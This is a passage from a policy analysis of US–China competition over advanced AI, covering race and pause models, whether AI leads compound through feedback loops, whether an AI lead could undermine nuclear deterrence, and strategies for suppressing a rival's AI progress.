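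A large gap between the states creates another problem. Suppose the leader would have an 88 per cent chance of winning if both behaved alike. When *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because it expects to win anyway, while the follower races because cutting corners gives it its only real chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". Limiting the gap could make a joint pause easier to reach in this range.

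A threshold of 1.6 is not very demanding if losing control could mean human extinction. But leaders also have to believe in the danger. Roussel and colleagues argue that they increasingly do, citing open letters, opinion polls, government safety institutes and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023. This evidence shows that concern grew, mostly in 2023 and 2024, but not that any government would give up the chance of winning.

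The model also has a more serious limitation, which is that a "pause" by both states would protect B from an uncontrolled AI but not from A. Pausing in the model means developing AI with maximum safety, and one state still wins in the end. When both pause in an even, winner-takes-all race, each has an equal chance of dominating and of being dominated, so each gets 0.5 on average. If B expected to lose this safer race, it would still have a motive to attack, and the model does not include attacks among the options.

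*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, does include them. Its first model is a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both choose to sabotage each other. The rivalry becomes more unstable when Root adds "wonder weapons" based on AGI, and still more unstable when he adds repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes. Cooperation becomes possible only when he includes risks that build up over time and threaten both sides, such as AI that its makers cannot control or that spreads to others.

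Root disagrees with Abraham and colleagues about whether repetition helps. In Abraham and colleagues' model it can, because each country has time to reward the other's patience. In both papers, though, cooperation depends mainly on shared dangers, because a state has a reason to stop only if the danger would also harm the winner. A state that fears only its rival has a reason to get ahead or to sabotage.

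### Checking the other side

Even states that want an agreement must be able to verify it. *The Manhattan Trap* draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that they weaken the inspected state. This is easiest when inspectors can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology is not yet integrated into the economy and the military.

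AI in general fails both tests. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would pass them, because it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see and which a country could keep separate from its military computers. They admit this could change if developers learned to train such a system across many small sites or with much less computing power. The project might also be hard to distinguish if companies reached superintelligence by gradually improving the models they already sell.

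A joint limit is easier to believe in than a promise of restraint, because B can check for violations and respond to them before A becomes dominant. B has this advantage only if it detects violations in time. In Abraham and colleagues' model, A keeps to the normal pace partly because B would otherwise accelerate too. If A secretly broke the agreement and gained a decisive strategic advantage before B noticed, B's threat to resume the race would no longer protect it. B would again have to rely on A's goodwill, so it might attack on suspicion of cheating alone.

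## Does a lead in AI widen by itself?

B can wait if A's lead will fade by itself, but if a lead of a few months can become permanent, B may have to act while it still looks harmless. Hendrycks and Khoja think A could pull away once AI does AI research autonomously, and Amodei thinks a temporary lead could become durable. Mazarr expects slower progress that gives a rival time to adapt.

### Two feedback loops

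The usual reason to expect a growing lead is that better AI finds better ways to train AI. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought, calls this a software feedback loop, to distinguish it from loops in which AI designs better chips or helps build more of them.

In another feedback loop, better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, which allow a company to train better AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that a company can benefit from this loop before AI has had much effect on the wider economy. AI companies can also spend the money before they earn it, because investors currently provide most of their budgets. However, 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that feedback loops other than algorithmic improvement may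 take 5 to 20 years to have their full effect, rather than a few months.

B's AI can also do research and earn money, so these loops could speed up both sides. Whether they widen the gap depends on how the growth of AI capability changes as AI improves.

### Why the form of growth matters

Suppose B does everything A does, but 0.1 units of time later. A's capability is 1 at time 0. It could then grow by the same amount in every period (linear growth), in proportion to its current level (exponential growth), or in proportion to the square of its current level, so that doubling A's capability makes it grow four times as fast. The table gives A's capability divided by B's in each case.

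| How A's capability grows | Time 0 | Time 0.9 | Time 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: 1 + *t* | 1.11 | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| Exponential: e^*t* | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| In proportion to its square: 1/(1 − *t*) | 1.1 | 2 | 11 |

Under linear growth the ratio keeps falling towards 1, and B's lag eventually hardly matters. Under exponential growth the ratio never changes. In the last case, B at time *t* is where A was at *t* − 0.1, so the ratio is

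(1.1 − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

By time 0.99, A has reached 100 and B only about 9, although B is still just 0.1 behind in time. A lead can therefore stay the same in months while the gap in capabilities becomes enormous. To keep A from being more than twice as capable, B would have to cut its lag from 0.1 at time 0.9 to 0.01 at time 0.99.

In the last formula, capability reaches infinity at time 1, which is impossible for any real technology. If capability were capped at 100, B would reach the cap at time 1.09 and the two would be equal again. A's advantage would then be brief, and it would be decisive only if A used that time to do something B could not reverse.

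Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth to infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply, because each pass through the feedback loop takes time. If each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last and takes three months to build, growth is only exponential. To reach infinity within a year, the generations would have to take six months, then three months, then six weeks, and so on. Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time, for example if each generation still takes three months but brings a larger proportional gain than the last. B would then fall further behind in capability, but less suddenly.

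### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if nobody added more researchers or chips. They focus on *algorithmic efficiency*, which doubles when a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. Higher efficiency produces better AI to do the research, but the next improvements may be harder to find because researchers have already found the easier ones.

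Progress accelerates by itself if a 1 per cent rise in efficiency speeds up the discovery of further improvements by more than 1 per cent. In the squared example above, the speed-up is 2 per cent. At exactly 1 per cent, growth is exponential, and below that it gradually slows. A laboratory could therefore automate all its research and its progress could still slow, if good ideas became scarce quickly enough. The mathematician I. J. Good missed this possibility in 1965 when he wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion.

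To estimate how strong the feedback is now, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many tests into a single score. They calculate that each one-point improvement would have to make AI research 15 per cent more productive in order to produce the next. On past trends, 15 per cent more research effort eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by 15 per cent, which is worth about one point on the index.

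The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, each point leads to a little over half of another point, so the feedback adds to progress but cannot keep it accelerating.

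Even 9 per cent may be too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains, and faster engineering does not speed up every part of research equally. If the true gain were twofold, the figure would be only about 4 per cent per point. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and each added point probably helps more with newer models than it did with older ones.

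The 15 per cent threshold is uncertain too. It is based on algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, but the paper also lists an estimate of tenfold annual growth. That estimate would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, and the engineers' reported gain would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that such an acceleration has not begun. Two of the paper's authors work at METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI. In a separate note, METR (2026) says the most uncertain link is how much improvements in AI speed up algorithmic progress, and that it cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

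AI companies' own figures show AI doing much more of their research. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and the percentages are based on ratings by the company's own models. Despite the increase, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

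These findings are compatible. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. A much larger acceleration would require AI to take over most of the remaining work, or people to do it much faster.

The overall trend also looks steady. According to Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Cunningham and colleagues treat capability as growing exponentially when the score rises in a straight line. On that scale, which is partly a convention, a follower that stayed a fixed time behind the leader would always have the same fraction of the leader's capability. This growth has needed rapidly growing inputs, since the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year.

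### What narrows a lead

B can copy A's successful experiments without paying for the ones that failed. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1, a model that improved its answers by reasoning for longer. OpenAI kept the details private, but announcing the result and publishing a graph of it made similar systems much easier to build. DeepSeek then copied and improved on American training techniques for its R1 model.

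B can also learn from A's products through distillation. A could prevent this by refusing to sell access to its best models, but that would weaken its revenue loop, because A would have less money to buy chips. American companies also compete with each other, so one that stops selling its best model may lose customers to the others.

B can close the gap almost at once by stealing the *weights* of A's model, the numbers that contain what the model learned in training. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that if a follower could still steal weights well into an intelligence explosion, the leader might never get far ahead. *The Free World Must Prevail*, from the essay series *Situational Awareness*, predicts that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, but warns that China could stay competitive unless American laboratories drastically improve their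 security. However, B needs chips to run the stolen model, and if A can run ten times as many copies, A will still do more research.

Stealing and copying may become harder as AI takes over the research. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, as posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that B could not recruit human spies inside a project staffed by AI, and that A's more advanced AI would make A much harder to hack. The commenter thinks even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it began an intelligence explosion years, or perhaps months, before anyone else, but only if nobody attacked it or imposed a severe trade embargo. The argument also assumes that A can trust its AI systems to keep secrets and that no human needs to know the important secrets.

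Shortages of computing power could slow A even if nobody copied it. AIs that do research need computing power to run experiments as well as to think, and in 2024 experiments already took up about 90 per cent of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development. Some new training methods also work well only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. If compute stays at 10, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further adds nothing.

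AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the process. Suppose training a model involves two steps that cost the same. If AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper and cannot improve the other, the total cost falls by slightly less than half. A might then appear to be widening its lead for a few months before the unimproved step limited its progress.

Such limits stop A from racing ahead, but they don't necessarily help B catch up. Which side gains depends on what is scarce. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) judges that the G7 countries and their partners dominate chips and cloud computing, while China leads in energy and dominates critical raw materials. It rates the two sides' AI models as equal, although others put American models months ahead. If chips remain the main constraint, A can keep its advantage even with no secrets left. If electricity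 becomes scarcer than chips, China may be better placed to expand.

### From better AI to greater power

B has to fear A's power, not its test scores. CNAS lists five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more control over the information that reaches people around the world
- new military capabilities
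- AI that pursues the wrong goals or escapes control on a large scale
- political effects that follow from these changes

Some of these could weaken A. An AI that escaped control might do more damage to A than to B, and mass unemployment could cause unrest in whichever country adopted AI fastest. Even if all goes well, A may fail to turn its AI into power, as CNAS warns. A system that matches human experts but costs more to run would do little for A's economy. A weapon designed by AI would also have to pass tests and go into production before it could threaten B.

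Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that smarter and faster decisions would bring smaller military advantages than people might expect. If policymakers agreed, preventive conflict over AGI should be unlikely. Overcoming B's nuclear deterrent would be the hardest test for A, but A might also gain a great deal of influence through economic growth alone.

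The country with the best models may not gain the most economically. CFR, an American foreign-policy institute, thinks labour markets, public finances, financial markets and readiness for social change will matter just as much. The size of the gain is also uncertain. Using a model, RAND estimates that embracing AI agents could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster, which over 20 years would make it about twice as large as it would otherwise have been. That would be a huge change, but rivals would have years to respond.

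*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), another RAND report, models when an economic lead becomes self-reinforcing. The model tracks how good each side's AI is, how widely it is used, and how much hardware each side has. Wider use can improve a side's AI by giving it more experience to learn from, and better AI encourages even wider use. A lead can therefore grow even if AI does not speed up AI research.

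Suppose copying and competition alone would shrink A's lead in quality and its lead in use at a rate of 0.2 a year each. If hardware is plentiful, the leads still grow when the product of the two feedback strengths exceeds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Strengths of 0.3 each would be enough, since their product is 0.09, but strengths of 0.1 each would not. In Sytsma's simulations, a shortage of hardware usually interrupts this process, and the lead then grows only if A reinvests its income in hardware fast enough.

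Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions, and the gap became self-reinforcing in about four-fifths of them. That share depends partly on the range he chose for the effect of a technology lead on its own growth, so it should not be read as a probability. Five-eighths of the values in that range make the lead self-reinforcing. Many of the resulting gaps were also modest. In runs where the leader's income did not reach 100 times the follower's within 20 years, it was on average only about 30 per cent higher. The 100-fold gaps nearly all involved a self-reinforcing technology lead and took about ten years on average to appear.

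The cause of the gap also affects whether B can still stop it. Sytsma tests a strong denial policy that starts when the leader's income is five times the follower's and limits the leader's access to advanced computing and its ability to build more. The policy prevents a 100-fold gap in 93 per cent of cases without a self-reinforcing technology lead, but in only about 12 per cent with one. B can wait and see how large A's advantage becomes if it comes mainly from reinvested income. If it comes from AI improving AI, B has to act much earlier, with less evidence that the danger is real.

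### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Under ordinary exponential growth, two economies that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. Forethought's 2025 essay suggests that AGI could change this by letting a country turn its output into more AI and robot workers, which would produce still more output. A larger economy would then grow faster than a smaller one.

The essay illustrates this with the same kind of growth as in the last row of the first table. If A's economy starts out twice the size of B's, it will be three times the size of B's when it has doubled, and six times when it has grown fivefold. The gap widens even if both sides start growing this way at the same time. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

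Trade complicates the argument, because countries that trade with one another grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so a trading bloc of all other countries would grow faster than it would. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought thinks the United States could reach about 70 per cent if AI raised its share as much as the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

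Forethought considers copying the strongest objection. American companies would profit most from their AI by combining it with factories, materials and workers abroad. For example, an American AI might show workers in a German factory how to build advanced robots, which would leave the robots and much of the knowledge in Germany. To prevent this, Washington would have to block many profitable sales and accept slower growth at first. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. It thinks this is most likely if the United States and its allies extend their existing chip controls.

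Forethought deliberately leaves out the possibility of an attack by the excluded countries. Even without an attack, B might eventually catch up if A's technology reached a natural limit. Forethought suggests that A could prevent this by using its temporary lead to claim most of the solar system's energy and materials, which B could not get by copying A's technology.

### Signs that a lead is compounding

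B would have good evidence of a compounding lead if A's progress accelerated without faster growth in its chips or staff, while B took as long as ever to match each new model. Faster progress after A doubled its spending on chips would be weaker evidence, because B might be able to double its spending too.

Suppose A gains 14 points a year on Epoch's index and B is eight months behind, as in the original example. The gap is then about 9 points. If A's pace doubled and B remained eight months behind, the gap would grow to about 19 points, even though the lead in months would be the same. B would have to halve its lag to four months to keep the gap at 9 points.

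B should also check whether A's gains extend beyond tasks with answers that a computer can easily verify, such as coding and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress could accelerate on these tasks without AI improving nearly as much at messier work that matters to the economy. Gains limited to these tasks might still help A build better AI, but they would be weaker evidence that A was about to become much more powerful. For signs of the revenue loop, Sytsma recommends watching how quickly a country puts AI to use, how heavily it invests in hardware, and how much its AI improves through use.

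AI companies hold much of the most useful information. Cunningham and colleagues want them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Publishing these figures could calm B if the feedback was weak, but A would have less reason to publish them if the feedback was strong. A might also keep its best models for its own research. The gap between the two countries' public models could then stay the same or shrink while the real gap grew.

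## Could an AI lead defeat nuclear deterrence?

Even if A's lead widens until B cannot catch up, B still has nuclear weapons, and Fearon expects these to protect B's vital interests however advanced A's AI becomes. If he is right, B loses its strongest reason for a preventive attack. But if AI let A destroy B's arsenal or block its retaliation, B would be at A's mercy. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a LessWrong post that takes AI "superweapons" seriously, grants that overcoming nuclear deterrence is "a high bar".

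### What a disarming strike would have to achieve

In a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani asked whether AI could end mutual assured destruction. They think it probably won't. In their interview with 80,000 Hours, they describe three ways A could escape retaliation. A could destroy all of B's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could disable the networks through which B orders a launch. Or it could build a missile defence good enough to stop whatever B fires back.

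Suppose B has 200 warheads available for retaliation. A strike that is 95 per cent effective leaves 10 of them, and one that is 99 per cent effective leaves 2. Even 2 warheads could kill a huge number of people if they reached A's cities.

These averages hide part of the risk because warheads survive in groups. Suppose ten submarines carry 20 warheads each, and A has a 95 per cent chance of sinking each submarine. A then has about a 60 per cent chance of sinking all ten and a 40 per cent chance of facing at least 20 warheads. Even at 99 per cent per submarine, at least one would escape about one time in ten. Winter-Levy says that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

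The number of surviving warheads needed to deter A is a political question. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think losing even a few cities would make any victory meaningless. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes optimists who expect even a vulnerable arsenal to deter strongly. American governments have long preferred damage limitation, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. On that view, an AI that could find 90 per cent of B's weapons would be valuable to A, partly because it would make A's threats more believable.

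### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

States protect their nuclear weapons mainly by hardening, such as putting missiles in reinforced silos, and by concealment. Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology is undermining both. The abstract of Lieber's talk at King's College London attributes this to more accurate weapons and a revolution in remote sensing. Lieber and Press conclude that nuclear deterrence is "neither automatic nor permanent" and want the United States to get better at destroying enemy nuclear forces.

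That analysis predates the current wave of AI, which could speed up a trend already under way. But even if arsenals become much easier to attack, eliminating one could still be hard, because A would have to find nearly every weapon.

Submarines are the hardest to find. The oceans are vast, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might help find them by combining faint signals from many kinds of sensor and by directing fleets of uncrewed vehicles. The US Navy tracked Soviet submarines quite well at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, but those submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open ocean.

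B could respond by jamming A's sensors, using decoys that play recordings of a submarine, or keeping its submarines in waters near home that it can guard. Fearon passes on a suggestion that a country could put missile submarines in a large lake, such as Lake Baikal in Russia, where no foreign navy could reach them. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least the next 20 years.

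Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which AI seems better suited to finding. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and AI could use them to narrow the search. But B can respond cheaply, without good AI of its own, by hanging netting over roads, building decoy trucks and driving the real ones faster. If B has 50 launchers and adds 450 convincing decoys, A has to destroy 500 vehicles or work out which ones are real.

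Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that A could avoid much of the problem by attacking without warning in peacetime. Most of B's submarines would be in port and its launchers in their garrisons, so A would have to search for only a few submarines at sea. B could reduce this danger by keeping more of its forces on patrol, but this would cost more and increase the risk of accidents.

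### Stopping the missiles that survive

Pimpale considers missile defence the key to the plan, because even a very good strike would probably miss some weapons. The United States has only 44 interceptors, and he puts each one's chance of a hit at 55 per cent. Suppose A had the same defence and one of B's submarines escaped with 20 warheads. If A fired two interceptors at each warhead, about four warheads would get through on average.

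If A could afford eight interceptors per warhead, the chance that even one warhead got through would be about 3 per cent. A would not need better interceptors if AI made existing ones very cheap. Pimpale imagines thousands of interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit, which a superpower's normal defence budget could cover.

However, this calculation assumes that each interceptor succeeds or fails independently. A decoy that fools one interceptor may fool all eight, and another decoy often costs B much less than another interceptor costs A. B could also use missiles that change course in flight, or attack the defence system itself. If A trained its AI on observations of B's missile tests, B could alter the tests to mislead it.

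The cost of missile defence would also have to fall a long way. Winter-Levy mentions plans to spend about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop every nuclear weapon. Russia, for example, is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, apparently partly because it worries about American missile defences.

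### Cutting off the order to launch

A might escape retaliation without destroying B's weapons if it could stop B from ordering their use. The US system for detecting an attack and sending orders to nuclear forces has more than 150 components, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. AI could help A locate some of B's mobile command posts, but Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most plausible route and the hardest to assess. An intrusion that only delayed B's response might still give A time to destroy more of B's weapons.

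Some parts of these systems would be very hard to disable by any means. Winter-Levy says some bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. B can disconnect its most important systems from outside networks, keep backups that use different software or no software at all, and use AI to find its own weaknesses. Fearon points out that B could eventually restore its communications, so A would have to destroy B's weapons or overthrow its government before then.

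B can also plan for losing its leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may instruct the commander to retaliate if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate automatically if it detected that the leadership was gone. Such plans make a strike on B's leaders much less useful, but an automatic system could start a nuclear war by mistake.

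### Could B adapt in time?

Most of these countermeasures work only if B has time to introduce them. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, argues that military progress has always been slow enough for rivals to protect their ability to retaliate, but that AI could change this by automating weapons research. Pimpale likewise thinks A's better AI would let it answer each countermeasure faster than B could devise the next. In a scenario set in the mid-2030s, he estimates that once A's AI lead was large enough, A would need two to five years to develop the ability to disarm B.

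Two to five years is plenty of time to add decoys and extra patrols and to protect communications better, though it is little time to build submarines. A would also need time to manufacture its interceptors and satellites, however quickly AI designed them. Pimpale accepts that physical experiments would eventually limit the pace of A's research.

Winter-Levy worries most about advances that B could not see. B would notice if A filled the oceans with sensors or built an enormous missile defence, but it might not notice if A became much better at interpreting data it already collected. B's forces could then be vulnerable for a time without B knowing it. Lalwani says that very fast AI progress could change their conclusion about deterrence, though both expect political and military institutions to move more slowly than the technology.

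Patell and Guest take their definition of a decisive strategic advantage from Coates, who concludes that sole possession of powerful AI would be unlikely to provide one. As they explain it, A would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept, which would require several demanding technical conditions to be met at once. The Coates manuscript they cite was still unpublished in February 2026, so its conclusion deserves less weight than one that other specialists have examined.

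The general reasoning is sound, though. If A needed five breakthroughs and had a 70 per cent chance of each, it would have only about a 17 per cent chance of all five. This assumes the breakthroughs are independent, so it may understate A's chances. An AI capable enough to solve the submarine problem would be more likely to solve the others too.

### A strike that A cannot rehearse

A can test parts of its plan by following B's launchers for years, trying to find its own submarines, and firing interceptors at practice targets. But it can't test whether everything would work at the same moment against an enemy trying to survive. It also can't try out malware on B's real command network, because B might take this for the start of an attack. Simulations would help only as far as A understood systems that B keeps secret.

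Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Suppose the system predicts that a strike has a 99.9 per cent chance of success, but the president thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its analysis omits something that would make the strike fail. The president should then put the overall chance of failure at about 5 per cent. A more confident prediction would barely change this figure, because nearly all of the estimated risk comes from the president's doubt about the system.

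Whether a 5 per cent risk is acceptable depends on the stakes. If A values disarming B at 10 and losing several cities at −1,000, it should attack only if the chance of failure is below about 1 per cent. Fearon adds that cyberattacks would make both sides less confident in complex operations, since neither could be sure that the other had not already tampered with its systems.

Some historical evidence supports this view. Pimpale describes a secret 1983 American study that found the United States might, under generous assumptions, be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. The US Navy could also track almost all Soviet missile submarines at the time. Many Americans believed they were close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union, but the United States did not try.

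A crisis would give A more reason to strike first. In peacetime, a strike that leaves B with 10 warheads exposes A to retaliation it would not otherwise have faced. If A believes that B is about to launch all 200, the same strike might look like a way to save most of A's cities. Fearon worries more about this mutual fear than about a planned attack. But B would probably have dispersed its launchers and submarines by then, so A's best opportunity would come in peacetime, when it has the least reason to attack.

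### Dominance without a disarming strike

Even if B's nuclear deterrent is secure, B may still fear being dominated by means short of nuclear war, because a nuclear threat is much less believable when lesser interests are at stake than when B's survival is.

Winter-Levy thinks these fears are easy to exaggerate. The United States has an economy about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet it has trouble forcing Russia to give way on matters important to Moscow. He also says that attempts to coerce nuclear states through sanctions, cyberattacks or propaganda have had very mixed results.

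But A might win on issues that B cares about less. Fearon accepts that the first country to use advanced AI on the battlefield might be able to seize disputed territory, as drones helped Azerbaijan do in Nagorno-Karabakh. Better targeting could also help China disable American forces in the Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Fearon guesses that AI will generally help defenders more, because attackers have to expose themselves as they advance.

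Countries without nuclear weapons have more to fear from a rival's AI lead. LawAI, a research institute, warns that the first country with AGI might be able to defeat every other country in a conventional war, and might attack before its rivals developed AGI. Nuclear arsenals are the main obstacle it considers to such an attack. A country without them would have to rely on an ally being willing to risk nuclear war to defend it.

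Subnuclear dominance could also be a step towards a strategic monopoly. Delaney expects a sufficiently large AI lead to bring a decisive economic advantage, then an industrial one, and eventually a military one. A would need enormous industrial power to build the missile defence that Pimpale describes. If B waits to respond until A starts building it, B may already be too weak to keep up.

This gives B a good reason to spy on A's AI projects, steal A's technology or try to slow its progress. It is a much weaker reason for a missile strike on A's data centres, because A's nuclear weapons also deter B. If B can count on its own deterrent to keep its losses tolerable, it would be strange for B to risk nuclear war to avoid them.

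### Acting on a false belief

B might also attack because it wrongly believes A is about to escape retaliation. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage warns that a state in this position could feel an overwhelming need to strike first, "even with incomplete information". He points out that the superpowers had years to develop their ideas about nuclear deterrence, whereas AI could transform the situation within weeks or months.

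States have often misjudged each other's technology. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* cites Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that surprised Americans in 1957, and DeepSeek's recent success with low-cost models. By contrast, the United States and Britain detected the first Soviet atomic test fairly easily, because aircraft with paper filters collected radioactive particles from the air. An AI breakthrough leaves no such trace. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate.

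Uncertainty also affects the two sides differently. A has to be almost certain that a disarming strike would work before launching one, so doubt holds it back. But B may be alarmed by a modest chance that A will soon be able to carry one out. B's leaders could accept everything Winter-Levy and Lalwani say about testing and still fear that A's leaders would trust their AI too much.

Experts disagree about whether faster AI progress would make such mistakes more likely. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows what rivals can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because it encourages companies and governments to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on openness, but expecting openness seems optimistic if each side believes the other's survival plans depend on secrecy. A fast, secret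 race would give B less time to correct a false belief.

B has safer ways to respond to its fears than attacking A. It can strengthen its nuclear forces and check its command systems for weaknesses, as Winter-Levy and Lalwani recommend for governments generally. But if B is in a hurry, it may choose dangerous measures, such as letting lower-ranking officers order a launch. Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear states are more likely to adopt AI in ways that risk very rapid escalation when they are less confident that they could retaliate. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, notes that an AI system that reliably found submarines could erode that confidence.

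## Stopping the rival or limiting the gap: what each aim requires

Before B tries to hold A back, it needs some idea of what would be enough. Absolute suppression would keep A's AI below some level, and B may want that limit to apply to everyone or only to A. Relative suppression would change the gap between the two sides, and B may want a gap so small that neither can dominate, or a large gap in its own favour.

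### Four aims

| Aim | What counts as success | Whom the state must hold back | When it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ceiling on everyone | Nobody's AI passes a set level | Every developer, including its own | When developers can safely go higher |
| A ceiling on the rival alone | The rival's AI stays below a set level | The rival | When the rival gives up for good |
| A gap too small for either side to dominate | Neither side could overpower the other | Whichever side is ahead | When the gap is small enough, until it grows again |
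| A lasting lead | Its own side stays well ahead | The rival | When the lead reaches a chosen size, if the state has chosen one |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits on AI development that would apply to everyone. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and bans research that brings superintelligence closer, while people keep using today's safe AI. The restrictions would last until developers could continue without risking catastrophes such as human extinction. Verification is a key part of the proposal because the parties would not trust each other. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

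MAIM could produce a similar ceiling without a treaty. Barnett and Scher describe a situation in which the threat of interference makes every party keep its AI at a low level. Hendrycks and colleagues intend any such standoff to be temporary.

Stokes wants Washington to rehearse an intervention that would keep China from developing AGI while American companies continued their own work. This aim has no natural end, because China could try again whenever it thought it might succeed. The United States could stop guarding against this only if it became so strong that a Chinese AGI no longer worried it, and by then it might have a decisive strategic advantage of its own.

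The choice between these two ceilings matters less to Russia, which has little advanced AI of its own to give up.

Keeping the gap small appeals mainly to the side that is behind. Delaney thinks China would be unlikely to lose its place as a great power if its AI always remained nearly as good as America's. A state with this aim has to hold back whoever is ahead, so if it slows its rival enough to take the lead, it has to slow itself down too.

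Sullivan and Anthropic want a lasting American lead. CSIS describes export controls as half of a strategy in which Washington restricts China's computing power while expanding its own through industrial policy and foreign partnerships. Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead has no stopping point, but John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China, has proposed one. According to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), he would allow chip exports only while American data centres had at least ten times as much AI computing power as China's. China could then add one unit of computing power for every ten that the United States added. Its AI could keep improving indefinitely under this rule, so the rule is a clear case of relative suppression.

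### What one attack does, and what a reply does

In this example, A is four months ahead of B. If nobody interferes, A will reach a given level of AI in month 12 and B will reach it in month 16. The table shows how attacks would change these dates if each side otherwise kept to its usual pace.

| What happens | A reaches the level | B reaches the level | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Month 12 | Month 16 | A, by 4 months |
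| B delays A by 3 months | Month 15 | Month 16 | A, by 1 month |
| B delays A by 6 months | Month 18 | Month 16 | B, by 2 months |
| A then delays B by 6 months | Month 18 | Month 22 | A, by 4 months |

Suppose A leads B by four months. Delaying A by three months might satisfy B if B fears only a large gap. Delaying A by six months puts B ahead and gives A the same motive to delay its rival that B had. If A then delays B by six months, A regains its four-month lead, and both sides are six months behind where they would have been.

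Mutual sabotage can thus work as absolute suppression even when it fails completely as relative suppression. It delays the date when anyone first reaches the level from month 12 to month 18. One-sided sabotage achieves much less, because B still reaches the level in month 16 however long it delays A. An attack on the leader alone postpones a given level of AI by no more than the leader's lead. To postpone it longer, B has to stop its own work too.

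Overtaking A may be harder for B than the arithmetic implies. If B has relied on copying A, it will slow down somewhat when A stops, and a six-month delay might leave the two roughly level.

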